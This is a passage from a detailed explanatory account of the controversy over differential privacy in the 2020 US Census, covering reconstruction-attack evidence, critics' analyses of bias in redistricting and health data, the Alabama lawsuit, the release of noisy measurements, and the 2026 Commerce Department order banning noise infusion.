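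But the later account bears out the main complaint. The team compared the attack with two simple guessing methods that used the same information on block, sex and age band and differed only in how they chose race and Hispanic origin. One always chose the block's most common combination. It was right for 76 million people with the commercial list, compared with 68 million for the reconstruction, and for 205 million with the census-quality list, compared with 209 million. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, had already made the same guess and called it a "simple inference non-attack", because the Bureau intends people to learn a block's majority race from its tables.

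The national totals are therefore a poor measure of how much the tables leak about individuals. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7 per cent of people identified as White alone in 2020, anyone who guesses that a resident is White will probably be right. Like the inference about smokers, the guess doesn't depend on the resident's own record, so the Bureau's scientists don't count it as a breach.

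### People unlike their neighbours

To isolate what the census tables leak about individuals, the team looked at people whose race or Hispanic origin differed from the most common combination in their block. The most exposed of these people were also the only resident of their sex and age band in a block with only one possible reconstruction. The table shows how often an attacker who found a match was right about race and Hispanic origin.

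| Method | Everyone, commercial list | Everyone, census-quality list | Most exposed, commercial list | Most exposed, census-quality list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Guess the block's most common combination | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's residents | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

This is the Bureau's best evidence. If the Bureau left out the record of the only woman aged 30 to 34 in a block, the tables would contain nobody who could be mistaken for her. An attacker who learns her race from the tables must therefore have learned it from her record.

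The group contains 3.4 million people, about 1 per cent of the population. With the census-quality list, the attacker matched 2.4 million of them, 2.3 million correctly. Without swapping, all 3.4 million would have matched, so swapping hid about 28 per cent of the people it most needed to protect. With the commercial list, the attacker correctly matched 560,000. Even the 95.4 per cent for that list is generous, because it covers only entries with the right person in the right block. A buyer of the list would not have known which entries those were, though a landlord or neighbour would already know the address.

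A looser definition covers more people, but the attacker is less accurate. For the roughly 24 million people who were unlike their neighbours and lived in blocks with fewer than 100 residents, the attacker's matches were right more than half the time, at least 32.6 percentage points better than proportional guessing.

Ruggles and Van Riper had also discussed blocks with fewer than ten people, where the early reconstruction matched just over 20 per cent of records and their simulation guessed age and sex correctly in only 2.6 per cent of cases. They thought an error rate of nearly 80 per cent made the records useless to an attacker. But most of those errors concerned exact age, and they themselves observed that the main table "can easily be rearranged into individual-level format" with near-perfect accuracy for age groups. The two sides therefore agree about what the tables contain but disagree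 about whether a record with an age band but no name is dangerous.

Abowd and colleagues also ran the attack on 2010 records protected in other ways. When they used the census-quality list, 97.4 per cent of matches for the most exposed people were still right after swapping 5 per cent of housing units, and 77.9 per cent were right after swapping half. The 2020 system reduced this to 21.8 per cent, about the same as guessing in proportion. Swapping half the housing units also made the tables far less accurate than the 2020 system did on most measures. The 1980 Census's suppression rules would have withheld up to 87.7 per cent of the block-level redistricting tables.

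Differential privacy clearly did best in this comparison, but the team did not test every alternative. In *Response to Hullman's Blog Post*, Ruggles conceded that tiny blocks may pose a disclosure risk now that the Bureau has abandoned swapping, and suggested merging them with larger blocks.

### Can an attacker tell which records are right?

Computer scientists outside the Bureau addressed another weakness of the experiment, which is that an attacker gains little without being able to tell good reconstructions from bad ones. In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022) had a program start from random data and search for records that fit the published tables. They repeated the search many times and ranked each candidate record by how often it appeared. Because the real records are secret, they tested the method for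 50 tracts and 300 blocks on artificial records that the Bureau had released as a stand-in.

For tracts, when the program didn't have to identify the block, over 90 per cent of its highest-ranked candidates were real for lists up to half as long as the number of distinct records in the tract. The program beat guesses based on the national, state or county population. When it started from random data, the only guesses that beat it were those based on half of the tract's own records. It beat those too when it started from that half. The experiments ran on an ordinary desktop computer.

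Keller and Abowd (2023) welcomed the result on the Bureau's behalf in *Database reconstruction does compromise confidentiality*. They argued that an attacker who recovers only part of the database with confidence can still put people at risk.

Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2023), in *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction*, then reran the experiments and found that the top-ranked records were also the most common. The correlation between a record's frequency in the real data and in the reconstructions ranged from 0.71 to 0.99. A person who shares a record with dozens of neighbours is hard to single out, and the method almost never identified rare records. It also invented 4 to 48 times as many kinds of record as the data contained.

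Dick and colleagues replied that having the same record as someone else doesn't protect a person's privacy. If two married men of 46 share every attribute in a survey, including income, an attacker who recovers their record learns both men's income without knowing which man is which. Sánchez and colleagues answered that the method would also produce many false records that match the men's description but show different incomes, so the attacker could not be sure of either man's income.

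Common records are also the least worrying by the Bureau's standard, since an attacker could often infer them from the neighbours. The ranking therefore adds little evidence that people who stand out are at risk. The Bureau's experiment provides stronger evidence, because there the attacker can prove that only one set of records fits a block.

### From possibility to harm

All this evidence concerns what an attacker could do. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, finds no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers. *Anonymization*, a review of privacy research, identifies no successful attack of this type on real published statistics except the one carried out by the Bureau itself. The lack of cases is some evidence that the risk is low, though a successful attacker would have little reason to announce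 the attack and the victims might never find out.

An attacker would also struggle to confirm a match. Ruggles quotes Ron Jarmin, then the Bureau's acting director, who wrote that more than half of the commercial matches were wrong and that "an external attacker has no means of confirming them". Abowd disagreed and suggested that an attacker could do fieldwork. The later results weaken Jarmin's point but do not refute it. An attacker can now prove that a record was in the swapped file, but not that it belongs to a named person. The attacker can still estimate the chance of being right from a small survey or from the success rates the Bureau has published.

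The two sides also disagree about what an attacker would gain. Ruggles and Van Riper note that the census asks about only a few basic characteristics, which outsiders can often find in voter or property records, and doubt that anyone would go to so much trouble to get them. Abowd and colleagues reply that they used race and Hispanic origin only as an illustration, and that other answers could reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child, an older person living alone or a household that exceeds the limit in its lease. Those examples are more troubling, but the team did not reconstruct any of them, so nobody has measured that risk.

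Census data have contributed to serious harm. Dick and colleagues recall that officials used them to find Japanese Americans for internment during the Second World War, and that the Department of Homeland Security used special tabulations to track Arab Americans in 2002. In both cases the government used census data directly, without an outsider reconstructing records. The cases show that information about race and ancestry can be dangerous, but they provide little evidence of how likely a reconstruction attack is.

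Keller and Abowd don't think an agency should wait until someone is harmed before acting. They compare reconstruction to a newly discovered security flaw in a company's software, which the company would be irresponsible to leave unfixed until a hacker exploited it. The comparison fairly describes the weakness, but fixing software usually has little downside for users, while noise makes census figures less accurate for everyone who relies on them. The likelihood and severity of harm from an attack therefore matter more here.

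### The baseline

Much of the dispute is about which baseline the attack should be compared with. Ruggles and Van Riper compared it with random draws from the national population, adjusted for the majority race of each block. Francis used the majority race alone and regarded it as information the Bureau meant to publish. Abowd and Hawes reject that premise. One record can determine the majority race in a block of three people, and they consider even that statistic unsafe to release without protection.

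The ideal comparison for each person is with the tables the Bureau would have published without that person's record. The team could not rerun the census hundreds of millions of times, so it used the two guessers as approximations. The definition of differential privacy already includes the comparison with and without a person's record, so it doesn't need a separate estimate of what an attacker could have guessed. A test of whether a guarantee is strong enough in practice does need that estimate, and its result depends on whose risk it measures. The attack on the 2010 Census did little better than guessing on average across the whole population, but far better for people unlike their neighbours. This leaves open whether an attack should have to beat guessing for the average person or only for the person who is hardest to guess.

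## The case of demographers and other data users against the noise

Many people who work with census figures thought the noise did too much damage to the data, regardless of what the reconstruction attack had shown. States use these figures to draw electoral districts, and health departments use them to calculate death rates. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, note that the figures also guide the distribution of over $675 billion in federal funds. All these users rely on the same tables and cannot run a second census to check them.

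### What the critics wanted

Ruggles and three colleagues made the legal objection in 2019, arguing that differential privacy was inconsistent with the Bureau's statutory duties, history and core mission. Congress had not changed the confidentiality rules in Title 13, and for decades the Bureau had treated detailed tables with exact block populations as lawful. On this view, the law forbids figures that identify a person's answers, but not figures from which someone might guess a characteristic of an unnamed resident. The Bureau answered that the same confidentiality duty requires stronger methods once computers can rebuild the records behind the tables.

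Data users also objected that the noise was unfair, since small places and small groups lose the most accuracy. A rural demographer told a 2022 National Academies meeting that in the United States this practically assured accurate data for white and urban populations and inaccurate data for everyone else.

Critics also doubted that the noise gave much protection. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, predicted the race of 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and the racial make-up of their blocks. The predictions were wrong for 10.0 per cent of voters with the published 2010 tables and for 9.9 per cent with noisy data at ε = 12.2. The final settings also changed the error rate little. But the guarantee of differential privacy doesn't cover inferences of this kind, and an average over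 all voters is weak evidence about people unlike their neighbours.

The critics wanted different things. Ruggles doubted that the Bureau needed the new method. The National Congress of American Indians wrote to the Bureau's director about the method in 2020, and the Bureau later changed the algorithm to make totals for tribal areas more accurate. Advancing Justice-AAJC's *Preliminary Report* (2021), on Latinos, Asian Americans and redistricting, raised serious concerns about differential privacy "as currently envisioned by the Bureau", which did not rule out a better version. The Campaign Legal Center (2021), a voting rights group, considered how the method might help or hinder voting rights.

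Some users' needs conflicted directly with confidentiality. In *Five stages of accepting provably robust anonymization*, the privacy engineer Desfontaines (2024) quotes a state demographer who said that users could already build something like a file of individual records from past census tables, and that doing so was "just a pain in the neck". The detail this demographer valued also made a reconstruction attack possible. To answer the argument that census data are too bland to hurt anyone, Desfontaines cites Os Keyes and Abraham Flaxman, who simulated census releases and looked for children whose recorded sex had changed between them. With the 2010 protections, they could identify 605 transgender children.

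### How post-processing creates bias

The noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it. The TopDown Algorithm introduces bias afterwards, when it turns the noisy measurements into figures that look like ordinary counts.

Suppose a town of 100 people has one resident in each of four blocks and 96 in a fifth. The town's total is fixed. The noise adds 4 to two of the small blocks, subtracts 4 from the other two and leaves the large block unchanged.

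| Block | True count | Noisy measurement | Negatives raised to zero | Total restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 96 | 96 | 96 | 94 |
| Town | 100 | 100 | 106 | 100 |

Raising the negative counts to zero adds six people to the total. To restore the total, the agency chooses the non-negative counts with the smallest sum of squared changes from the noisy measurements. This takes 2 from each block that still has residents. The small blocks end up with 6 people between them instead of 4, and the large block loses 2.

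Other draws give different results, but the errors don't cancel out. The large block loses about 1.6 people on average across the 16 equally likely ways to add 4 to, or subtract 4 from, each of the four small blocks. The real algorithm has several stages and far more cells, but the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes the same pattern, with small populations pushed up and larger ones pushed down.

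Such errors recurred when the Bureau ran the final algorithm twice on the 2010 records. The errors in towns' voting-age populations had a correlation of 0.63 between the runs. Kenny and colleagues squared this and concluded that about 40 per cent of the variance was systematic, which seems too low. If each error is a fixed bias plus fresh random noise, the systematic share equals the correlation, or about 63 per cent. For the total populations of census tracts, which the algorithm measured directly, the correlation was close to zero.

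John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, accepts much of this complaint. In *Noisy Measurements Are Important* (2024), he calls the ban on negative counts "the accuracy culprit" and writes that a larger privacy budget can't reasonably control the resulting error, though tuning the algorithm can greatly reduce it. He also defends the step, because post-processing kept over 90 per cent of the zeros in the confidential tables at zero in the published ones. The 2021 Census of England and Wales, which used a different kind of noise instead of differential privacy, also removed negative counts and has the same slight bias.

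### Death rates and rural counties

Health researchers were among the first to test the Bureau's demonstration data. A death rate is very sensitive to errors in the population count when the population is small. If three people die in an age group of eight, the rate is 37.5 per cent, but if the published population is two, the calculated rate is 150 per cent.

In *Differential Privacy in the 2020 Census Will Distort COVID-19 Rates* (2021), Hauer and Santos-Lozada applied observed COVID-19 death rates by age to the noisy populations and found impossible rates of this kind. The distortion was particularly large in groups of fewer than 1,000 people, which made up 40 per cent of the groups formed by county, age and sex, and 60 per cent of those formed by race. When the study appeared early that year, every available set of demonstration data had ε = 4 for persons.

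In *How differential privacy will affect our understanding of health disparities* (2020), Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery tested how differential privacy with an early privacy budget affected death rates for the whole population and three racial and ethnic groups. Santos-Lozada said in Route Fifty's *Researchers raise concerns with differential privacy use on census data* (2020) that the noisy data undercounted minorities in rural areas and overcounted them in urban ones. According to *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor*, switching from swapping to differential privacy would, for example, raise the calculated death rate of Black residents in McCulloch County, Texas, by about a third and lower that of Hispanic residents in Clarke County, Virginia, by about 18 per cent. The rates for White residents would hardly change, so the apparent gap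 between groups would depend on the method.

*Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping* used three sets of demonstration data to study premature deaths by census tract in Massachusetts and Georgia. In Massachusetts, early versions of the data produced larger errors for Black residents than for White residents, but newer versions reduced this gap. The broad patterns of inequality by race and deprivation were still visible despite the noise.

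The rural problem persisted under the final settings. At county level, total populations and counts of non-Hispanic White residents stayed close to the published 2010 figures. Counts of Black, Hispanic and American Indian residents differed more, and the discrepancies grew sharply from urban to rural counties. The National Rural Health Association used such findings to object to the method in its *Rural Census Data and Privacy Policy Brief* (2022).

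These comparisons both overstate and understate the damage. They treat the published 2010 tables as correct, although swapping had already altered the counts by race. They also mostly report errors as percentages, so a figure of 13 for a county with 10 Hispanic residents is a 30 per cent error. An error of three people makes little difference to a funding formula, but a health department can't use the figure to calculate a death rate for those residents.

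Hauer and Santos-Lozada asked for a larger privacy budget, which the Bureau later granted, and advised users to pool data. The Bureau also told users to combine blocks into larger areas. A typical error of 5 people in a block of 23 is 22 per cent of its population. If the errors are independent, combining 25 such blocks raises the typical error to only about 25 people, or 4 per cent of the combined population of 575.

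The advice to combine areas works only for people who can choose their areas. A small tribe or town needs its own figures to govern itself, and pooling several years or counties may hide the difference a health researcher is looking for. Errors in nearby areas may also go in the same direction and so cancel less than the square-root rule suggests. Statistical smoothing is an alternative. *Reconstruction of age distributions from differentially private census data* fits smooth curves to each county's noisy age counts, using demonstration data from May 2020 and March 2022.

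### Drawing districts

The Bureau had tuned the algorithm for redistricting, and researchers disagreed most sharply about this use. US law requires districts to have nearly equal populations. For state legislative districts, courts normally accept a gap of up to 10 per cent between the largest and smallest, or roughly 5 per cent either side of the average. Congressional districts get almost no leeway, and many states balance them to within one person.

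Kenny and colleagues (2021) had a computer draw thousands of realistic district maps with noisy 2010 data, then measured the districts with the original 2010 figures, whose total populations were exact. At ε = 12.2, they drew 10,000 maps of Pennsylvania's congressional districts, allowing each district's population to differ from the average by at most 0.1 per cent, but 9,915 of the maps exceeded that limit when measured with the original figures. Precinct populations were off by an average of 18 people at ε = 12.2 and 33 at ε = 4.5.

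The errors also tended to lower the counts of precincts with a mix of White and non-White residents and raise those of more uniform precincts. Kenny and colleagues attributed this partly to the Bureau's accuracy target, which concerned the largest racial group in each area. The ban on negative counts may also contribute, because a uniform precinct has more empty racial categories for post-processing to raise.

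When they repeated their tests with the final budget of 19.61, errors in the total populations of existing congressional districts ranged from −216 to 319 people, compared with −2,153 to 2,164 at ε = 12.2. A congressional district has about 700,000 people, so the largest error was under 0.05 per cent. The bias against mixed precincts remained, at about half its earlier size. Precincts cut across the areas that the algorithm measured, and the Bureau had not tuned the algorithm for them. In 2023 the team evaluated the final settings and estimated the remaining undercount at one to three people in precincts and block groups that were 30 to 70 per cent non-White.

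Researchers who were less worried about the noise asked whether mapmakers could work around it. In *Census TopDown*, Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of the algorithm on reconstructed 2010 records for Texas. They gave the levels below the nation a combined ε between 0.25 and 2, much less than the Bureau eventually used. In Dallas County, they tested the regression that experts use in voting rights cases to estimate whether racial groups vote differently. The noise seemed to weaken the evidence of racially polarised voting, but mostly because the standard method gives a precinct with a handful of voters as much weight as one with thousands. When the team weighted precincts by votes cast, or dropped the tiny ones, the problem almost disappeared.

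Cianfarani and Cohen (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data*, extended the test of district populations to 93 state legislative chambers, using the final settings. They drew 100,000 maps for each chamber, keeping every district within 5 per cent of the average population in the noisy data. In half the chambers, at least 40 per cent of the maps broke that limit when checked against the original figures. When they drew the maps to a stricter limit of 4.5 per cent, violations of the 5 per cent limit disappeared in over half the chambers, and at 4 per cent they disappeared in 90 per cent of chambers.

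The precaution works because the noise is tiny compared with the leeway. In the Louisiana senate, the typical error was 0.08 per cent of a district's population, or about 90 people out of 116,000. The noise pushes a map over the limit only if the mapmaker has drawn some district very close to it, which happens often in statewide maps because they have many districts.

This answers the complaint about state legislatures but doesn't help with congressional districts, whose populations must be equal to within one person. Cohen and colleagues argue that census data were never accurate enough to justify one-person equality, and that no official rule demands it. Kenny and colleagues judged maps against the confidential count and concluded that, at ε = 12.2, the noise made it impossible to comply with equal population rules as courts and officials then interpreted them. Cianfarani and Cohen prefer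 the published figures as the legal benchmark because nobody can enforce a rule using confidential figures.

The evidence on minority representation is less settled. The Voting Rights Act often requires plaintiffs to show that they could draw an additional district in which a minority group is the majority. Kenny and colleagues re-examined a case about the East Ramapo school board in New York, inferring voters' race from their surnames and census blocks. Of the 6,774 simulated maps that had two such districts in the original data, 56 per cent appeared to have only one in the noisy data at ε = 12.2, and no map appeared to gain one.

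Cianfarani and Cohen found the opposite in state legislatures when they used the census's own race counts and the final settings. Among maps of the Georgia house, 9 per cent had a different number of majority-Black districts on the original data than on the noised data, and the original number was almost always lower. The figure rose to 66 per cent when they searched for maps with as many majority-Black districts as possible, as plaintiffs do. Such a search favours districts just above 50 per cent, and some of those are above it only because of the noise. Neither result supports a general claim that the noise hides minority districts. The effect depends on how people count voters and how they draw the map.

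Civil rights lawyers worried that opponents would use the noise against their maps. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union asked one of the two researchers about this in early 2022, in connection with cases in Georgia and Arkansas, but the defendants never raised the issue.

### Noise, swapping and miscounts

Census figures were never exact, because the Bureau misses some people, counts others twice and puts some in the wrong place. In their 2023 evaluation, Kenny and colleagues compared the Bureau's estimates of these errors with the error that each privacy method introduces.

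| Source of error | Average error in a block's total population |
|---|---|
| People missed or wrongly included | 5.5 |
| Other mistakes, such as wrong locations | 1.5 |
| TopDown Algorithm, final settings | 4.9 |
| Noisy measurements before post-processing | 39.1 |
| Swapping | 0 |

The variances of independent errors add, so if we treat these averages as standard deviations, as Kenny and colleagues did, the combined error before any privacy protection is √(5.5² + 1.5²), or 5.7 people. Adding the TopDown error raises it to 7.5, an increase of about a third.

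The average obscures what happens in small blocks, which matter most to the critics. Miscounting grows with block size, from about 0.4 people in blocks with fewer than ten residents to 14.5 in blocks with more than 1,000, while the privacy error varies much less. The noise is therefore by far the largest source of error in a tiny block, but it hardly matters in a large county.

Swapping had left every block's total population unchanged, so users clearly lost accuracy in those totals when the Bureau gave it up. For race, Kenny and colleagues found little evidence that the new method, the TopDown Algorithm, was less accurate than swapping. Both methods typically misstated a block's count of a racial group by about three people, when the median inhabited block has only 23 people. In the largest towns and cities, swapping tended to overcount White residents and undercount Hispanic, Black and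 Asian residents, and the TopDown Algorithm had a smaller average bias. These estimates are rough because the researchers had to derive them from the noisy measurements. The Bureau has never published its own measures of the error from swapping.

Miscounting also affects larger populations, where privacy noise is proportionally small. Cianfarani and Cohen cite estimates that the 2020 Census undercounted Black people by 3.30 per cent and Hispanic people by 4.99 per cent, while overcounting White people by 0.66 per cent. In *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy* (2022), Ryan Steed and colleagues found that errors already in the data misdirected far more federal education grant money than a differentially private mechanism would, and that these errors particularly disadvantaged marginalised groups.

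This puts the national stakes in proportion, but critics can reasonably reply that the Bureau adds noise on purpose, whereas it tries to reduce miscounting and can't eliminate it. Knowing that the error from noise is smaller than the error from miscounting also doesn't help a community that the census has already undercounted.

### The campaign for the noisy measurements

Many statisticians wanted the noisy measurements as well as the finished tables. In August 2021, 62 researchers asked the Bureau to release the measurements. They included Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, so the group was not asking the Bureau to abandon the method. The noisy measurements have no bias from post-processing, and the Bureau publishes how much noise it added to each, so researchers can calculate proper margins of error. Releasing them would also cause no further privacy loss, because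 the 2020 guarantee already covered them. William Sexton, one of the system's designers, had raised the possibility at a workshop in December 2019, but said the Bureau was waiting for feedback from users before committing.

Justin Phillips, represented by Harvard's Election Law Clinic, requested the files under the Freedom of Information Act and sued after the Bureau refused. According to Abowd, the refusal was correct because the stored files mixed noisy measurements with confidential information, and staff had to write new software to separate them. The parties settled in April 2023, and the Bureau agreed to release the redistricting file by August 23. It released that file on June 15 and the file for the more detailed tables in October. In January 2024 the court refused to award Phillips legal fees. It found persuasive evidence that, well before the request, the Bureau already intended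 to release such files.

The noisy measurement files proved hard to use. The redistricting tables contain about 1.5 billion independent statistics, but the file for them contains 16 billion noisy measurements. The more detailed tables contain 8 billion independent statistics, and their file contains 25 trillion measurements. Abowd writes that the file for the detailed tables, even compressed, would not have fit on the Bureau's data distribution servers, and that analysis makes sense only on large cloud systems. Users also need to understand the algorithm's code. Those who tried the files asked for better codebooks and for specifications linking the measurements to the published tables.

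The measurements also could not replace the published tables. A block's noisy total was off by 39.1 people on average, and often by more than the population of a typical block. Counts of Hispanic and multiracial residents were especially noisy because users have to add up many separate measurements to get them.

The files were most useful for checking the published data, as Kenny and colleagues showed in 2023. A published count is the true count plus the algorithm's total error, and a noisy measurement is the true count plus random noise that averages zero. Subtracting the noisy measurement from the published count cancels the true count, so the average difference over thousands of areas estimates the bias of the published tables without access to confidential records. The researchers could also estimate the uncertainty because the Bureau had released the results of two independent runs on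 the 2010 records, although it had deleted the noisy measurements from the first.

Abowd thinks researchers should press for different tables rather than better access to these files. The 2020 system produced ten noisy measurements for every redistricting statistic published, because the Bureau required artificial records for individual people and a figure in every cell for every block. A later set of tables, on detailed racial and ethnic groups, had neither requirement. Almost all of its 500 million statistics are noisy measurements, published with margins of error.

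Redistricting tables could take the same form, but many of their entries would be negative. The Bureau could instead combine small blocks or racial categories. Either change would need the agreement of the state officials who negotiate the format with the Bureau over the decade before each census. Their software is designed for a whole number of people in every block.

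## Courts, concessions and the 2026 ban on noise

The dispute reached a federal court in Alabama in March 2021, three months before the Bureau fixed its privacy budget for the redistricting tables. The judges never decided whether the noise was lawful. The Commerce Department defended the method in that case but banned it in 2026.

### Alabama's suit

The State of Alabama, Congressman Robert Aderholt and two Alabama voters sued the Department of Commerce and the Census Bureau on March 10, 2021. They objected to the noise and to the delay in redistricting data, which the Census Act required by March 31 but the Bureau then planned to deliver in September. They asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy while the case continued. Three judges heard arguments in May and refused the injunction on June 29.

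The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021) lists four claims against the noise. The first relied on section 141(c) of the Census Act, which entitles states to "tabulations of population" for redistricting. The plaintiffs took this to mean tabulations free from unlawful statistical manipulation. They also argued that skewed counts would dilute votes, violating the constitutional principle of one person, one vote. The other two claims used the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn an agency's decision if the agency broke the law, acted arbitrarily or skipped required steps.

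| Claim about the noise | What the judges decided |
|---|---|
| Census Act, brought by the state | Dismissed permanently, because the law gives states no right to sue |
| Census Act, brought by Aderholt and the voters | Dismissed for now, because any harm was still speculative |
| Dilution of votes | Dismissed for now, for the same reason |
| Administrative Procedure Act: unlawful decision | Dismissed for now, for the same reason |
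| Administrative Procedure Act: arbitrary decision and faulty procedure | Allowed to continue, but without an injunction, because the plaintiffs had waited too long |

Congress had given the right to sue to "any person aggrieved" by an unlawful statistical method, including residents of affected states, members of Congress and either house of Congress. The judges held that a state is not a "person" in this sense. Aderholt and the voters did qualify, but they also had to show an actual or imminent injury. The Bureau had not yet released the data, so nobody could tell whether the noise would weaken their votes. The plaintiffs' own expert, Michael Barber, had found that small places tended to gain people in the demonstration data, so the judges remarked that the noise might preserve some people's voting power. They considered the feared loss of federal funds equally speculative. The Bureau's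 decision to raise its privacy budget helped its defense, because the judges could cite its assurance that the final ε would keep the data accurate.

The procedural claim concerned what the Bureau had done in 2017 and 2018, so it did not depend on the finished data. But the plaintiffs sued about 42 months after the Bureau announced the method and 27 months after it published its plan for the census. They said they had not understood the extent of the problem until November 2020. This was hard to reconcile with their main argument, that the method was unlawful "no matter the epsilon". If the size of ε didn't matter, they could have sued in 2017. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Newsom (2021), one of the three judges, joined the decision in full but complained that the plaintiffs' account of their challenge had "morphed" during the case, seemingly to get round procedural obstacles.

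The plaintiffs had therefore sued before they could prove harm from the data, but too long after the decision to claim that it needed urgent correction. Other opponents of a privacy method could easily face the same problem, because an agency usually chooses its method years before anyone can see how it affects a particular town or voter.

The judges thought the plaintiffs might return once the data were out. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, pointed out that the court had not ruled on the merits (Roll Call, 2021). But by then the Bureau had promised the redistricting data by August 16, a date the plaintiffs had accepted as workable, and they soon dropped the case. The court granted their request to dismiss it on September 9, according to the American Redistricting Project. The dismissal was without prejudice, the Brennan Center notes, so they could sue again.

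The judges did not decide the main legal questions: whether "tabulations of population" may contain deliberate noise, and whether Title 13 requires stronger protection than swapping. They described the Bureau's fear of reconstruction attacks but did not assess whether that fear justified the new method.

### The survey that kept its old protection

Outside court the Bureau conceded more. It had already raised the privacy budget, and it later released the noisy measurements. It also did not extend differential privacy to the American Community Survey, which questions a sample of households every year. The survey covers 40 or more topics, including income, disability and housing costs, and is the only source of local figures on most of them. In December 2022 the Bureau said the science did not yet exist to produce a formally private version of the whole survey.

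A survey is harder to protect this way than a census. Removing one person from a census changes a count by one. If each survey respondent stands for 40 people, removing one respondent changes an estimated count by 40, so the noise must be 40 times as large for the same ε. For a single count at ε = 1, the typical error would rise from 1.4 people to about 57. Random sampling makes up for part of the difference, because an attacker can't be sure who took part. But the survey also has far more questions than the census, and all the tables would have to share one privacy budget.

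The survey therefore kept its older protections. Data users had avoided differential privacy, but their data still contained noise because some of those protections also changed values at random.

Opponents of the 2020 method returned to court in September 2025, when two groups of young Republicans in Florida challenged both the method and the Bureau's estimates of how many people lived in group quarters that had not responded. Nine months later, the Department banned noise in all new statistics from the Bureau.

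### What the order requires

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), or Department Administrative Order 216-26, took effect on June 4, 2026. It covers the statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the national accounts, release to the public. It ranks three kinds of disclosure avoidance:

- Coarsening, which includes rounding, grouping and the use of ranges, is the preferred method for every product.
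- Suppression is a last resort, for cases where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would "substantially defeat the accuracy or usability" of the product.
- Noise infusion is forbidden for every product.

The order defines noise infusion as modifying a dataset by adding random values to certain entries. The Census Bureau reads this definition broadly. Its August 2026 article, *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, lists swapping and synthetic data (artificial records) among the forbidden methods, although a narrow reading might have allowed swapping because it moves real values between places. The Bureau therefore can't go back to swapping, its main protection in 2010, which some critics of differential privacy had thought adequate.

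The Department called noise inconsistent with its own policies, not illegal, and stated that the order must not be read to conflict with any law. Title 13 still forbids publications that identify a person's answers. Before each release, the responsible bureau's director must work with the Department's lawyers to evaluate the laws that apply to that product. If neither coarsening nor suppression can make a table safe enough to satisfy Title 13, the Bureau must not publish it.

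The ban applies only to new products, so the 2020 tables stay as they are. Outside researchers who use confidential records in the government's secure data centres may still add noise to their results, and so may Bureau employees in papers they present as their own views. The Bureau may also produce new tables from internal files that already contain noise, provided it adds no more. For some time, users may therefore receive figures that comply with the order but still contain random errors.

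Redistricting is probably the hardest case. Soon after the order, NPR's Hansi Lo Wang reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) that it could reduce the data available for drawing districts. The Census Act lets states choose the areas for which they want population tables, and states have long received tables for single blocks. Merging small blocks could conflict with the states' choices, and withholding a block's population would leave them without its table. The Bureau might instead publish exact block totals, as it did in 2010, with less detail on race and age. But lawyers need figures on race and voting age for small areas to apply the Voting Rights Act.

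### The case for the order

The Department argues that an agency's first duty is to publish accurate and objective information. In its article, the Bureau adds that noise had raised concerns that its statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy, and calls the order "a positive shift". It cites no measurement of how much trust it had lost, but years of complaints about the 2020 data make some loss plausible.

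Coarsening also has advantages. A statement that a block has between 20 and 29 residents is vague but true. If the Bureau instead reports 28 residents for a block of 23, a local official who knows the block can see that the figure is wrong, and may then doubt the others. Users can also tell, without understanding ε or downloading noisy measurements, that a figure rounded to the nearest ten is off by at most five, whereas random noise from a bell curve has no strict limit.

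Ruggles and Abowd, who were on opposite sides of the earlier dispute, had both suggested coarsening the data by merging small blocks, at least as one tool among several. Merging blocks did not require a ban on every other method.

### The case against it

Data users objected almost at once. The Population Association of America (PAA) and four other organisations warned that the order would mean less privacy, less usable data or both, and complained that it lacked transparency (PAA, *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, 2026). The Association of Public Data Users repeated the warning in August in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026). Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, argued that taking away useful tools does not remove the trade-off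 between detail, accuracy and confidentiality.

The history of noise supports this objection. North Carolina's state budget office (NC OSBM, 2026) points out that the Bureau had developed such methods since the 1970s so that it could publish more data on smaller places and populations. Without noise, the Bureau must protect the same people by publishing less about them. The Bureau acknowledges in its August article that coarsening and suppression can reduce the detail available for small areas and groups, where the confidentiality risks are highest. These are largely the same places and groups that lost the most accuracy in 2020. In *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), the Georgetown Center for Children and Families raises the same worry about figures used in health research.

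Some of the earlier critics joined the protest. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on September 4 to complain that the order had delayed the American Community Survey. The signatories included Advancing Justice-AAJC, which had criticised the Bureau's plans in 2021, and IPUMS, the University of Minnesota data centre that Ruggles founded. They asked the Department to resolve the delay and defended noise infusion as a family of methods that agencies had used for years. Their signatures don't show that they had come to like the 2020 algorithm. A user can consistently think that the Bureau added too much noise to the census and that a complete ban goes too far.

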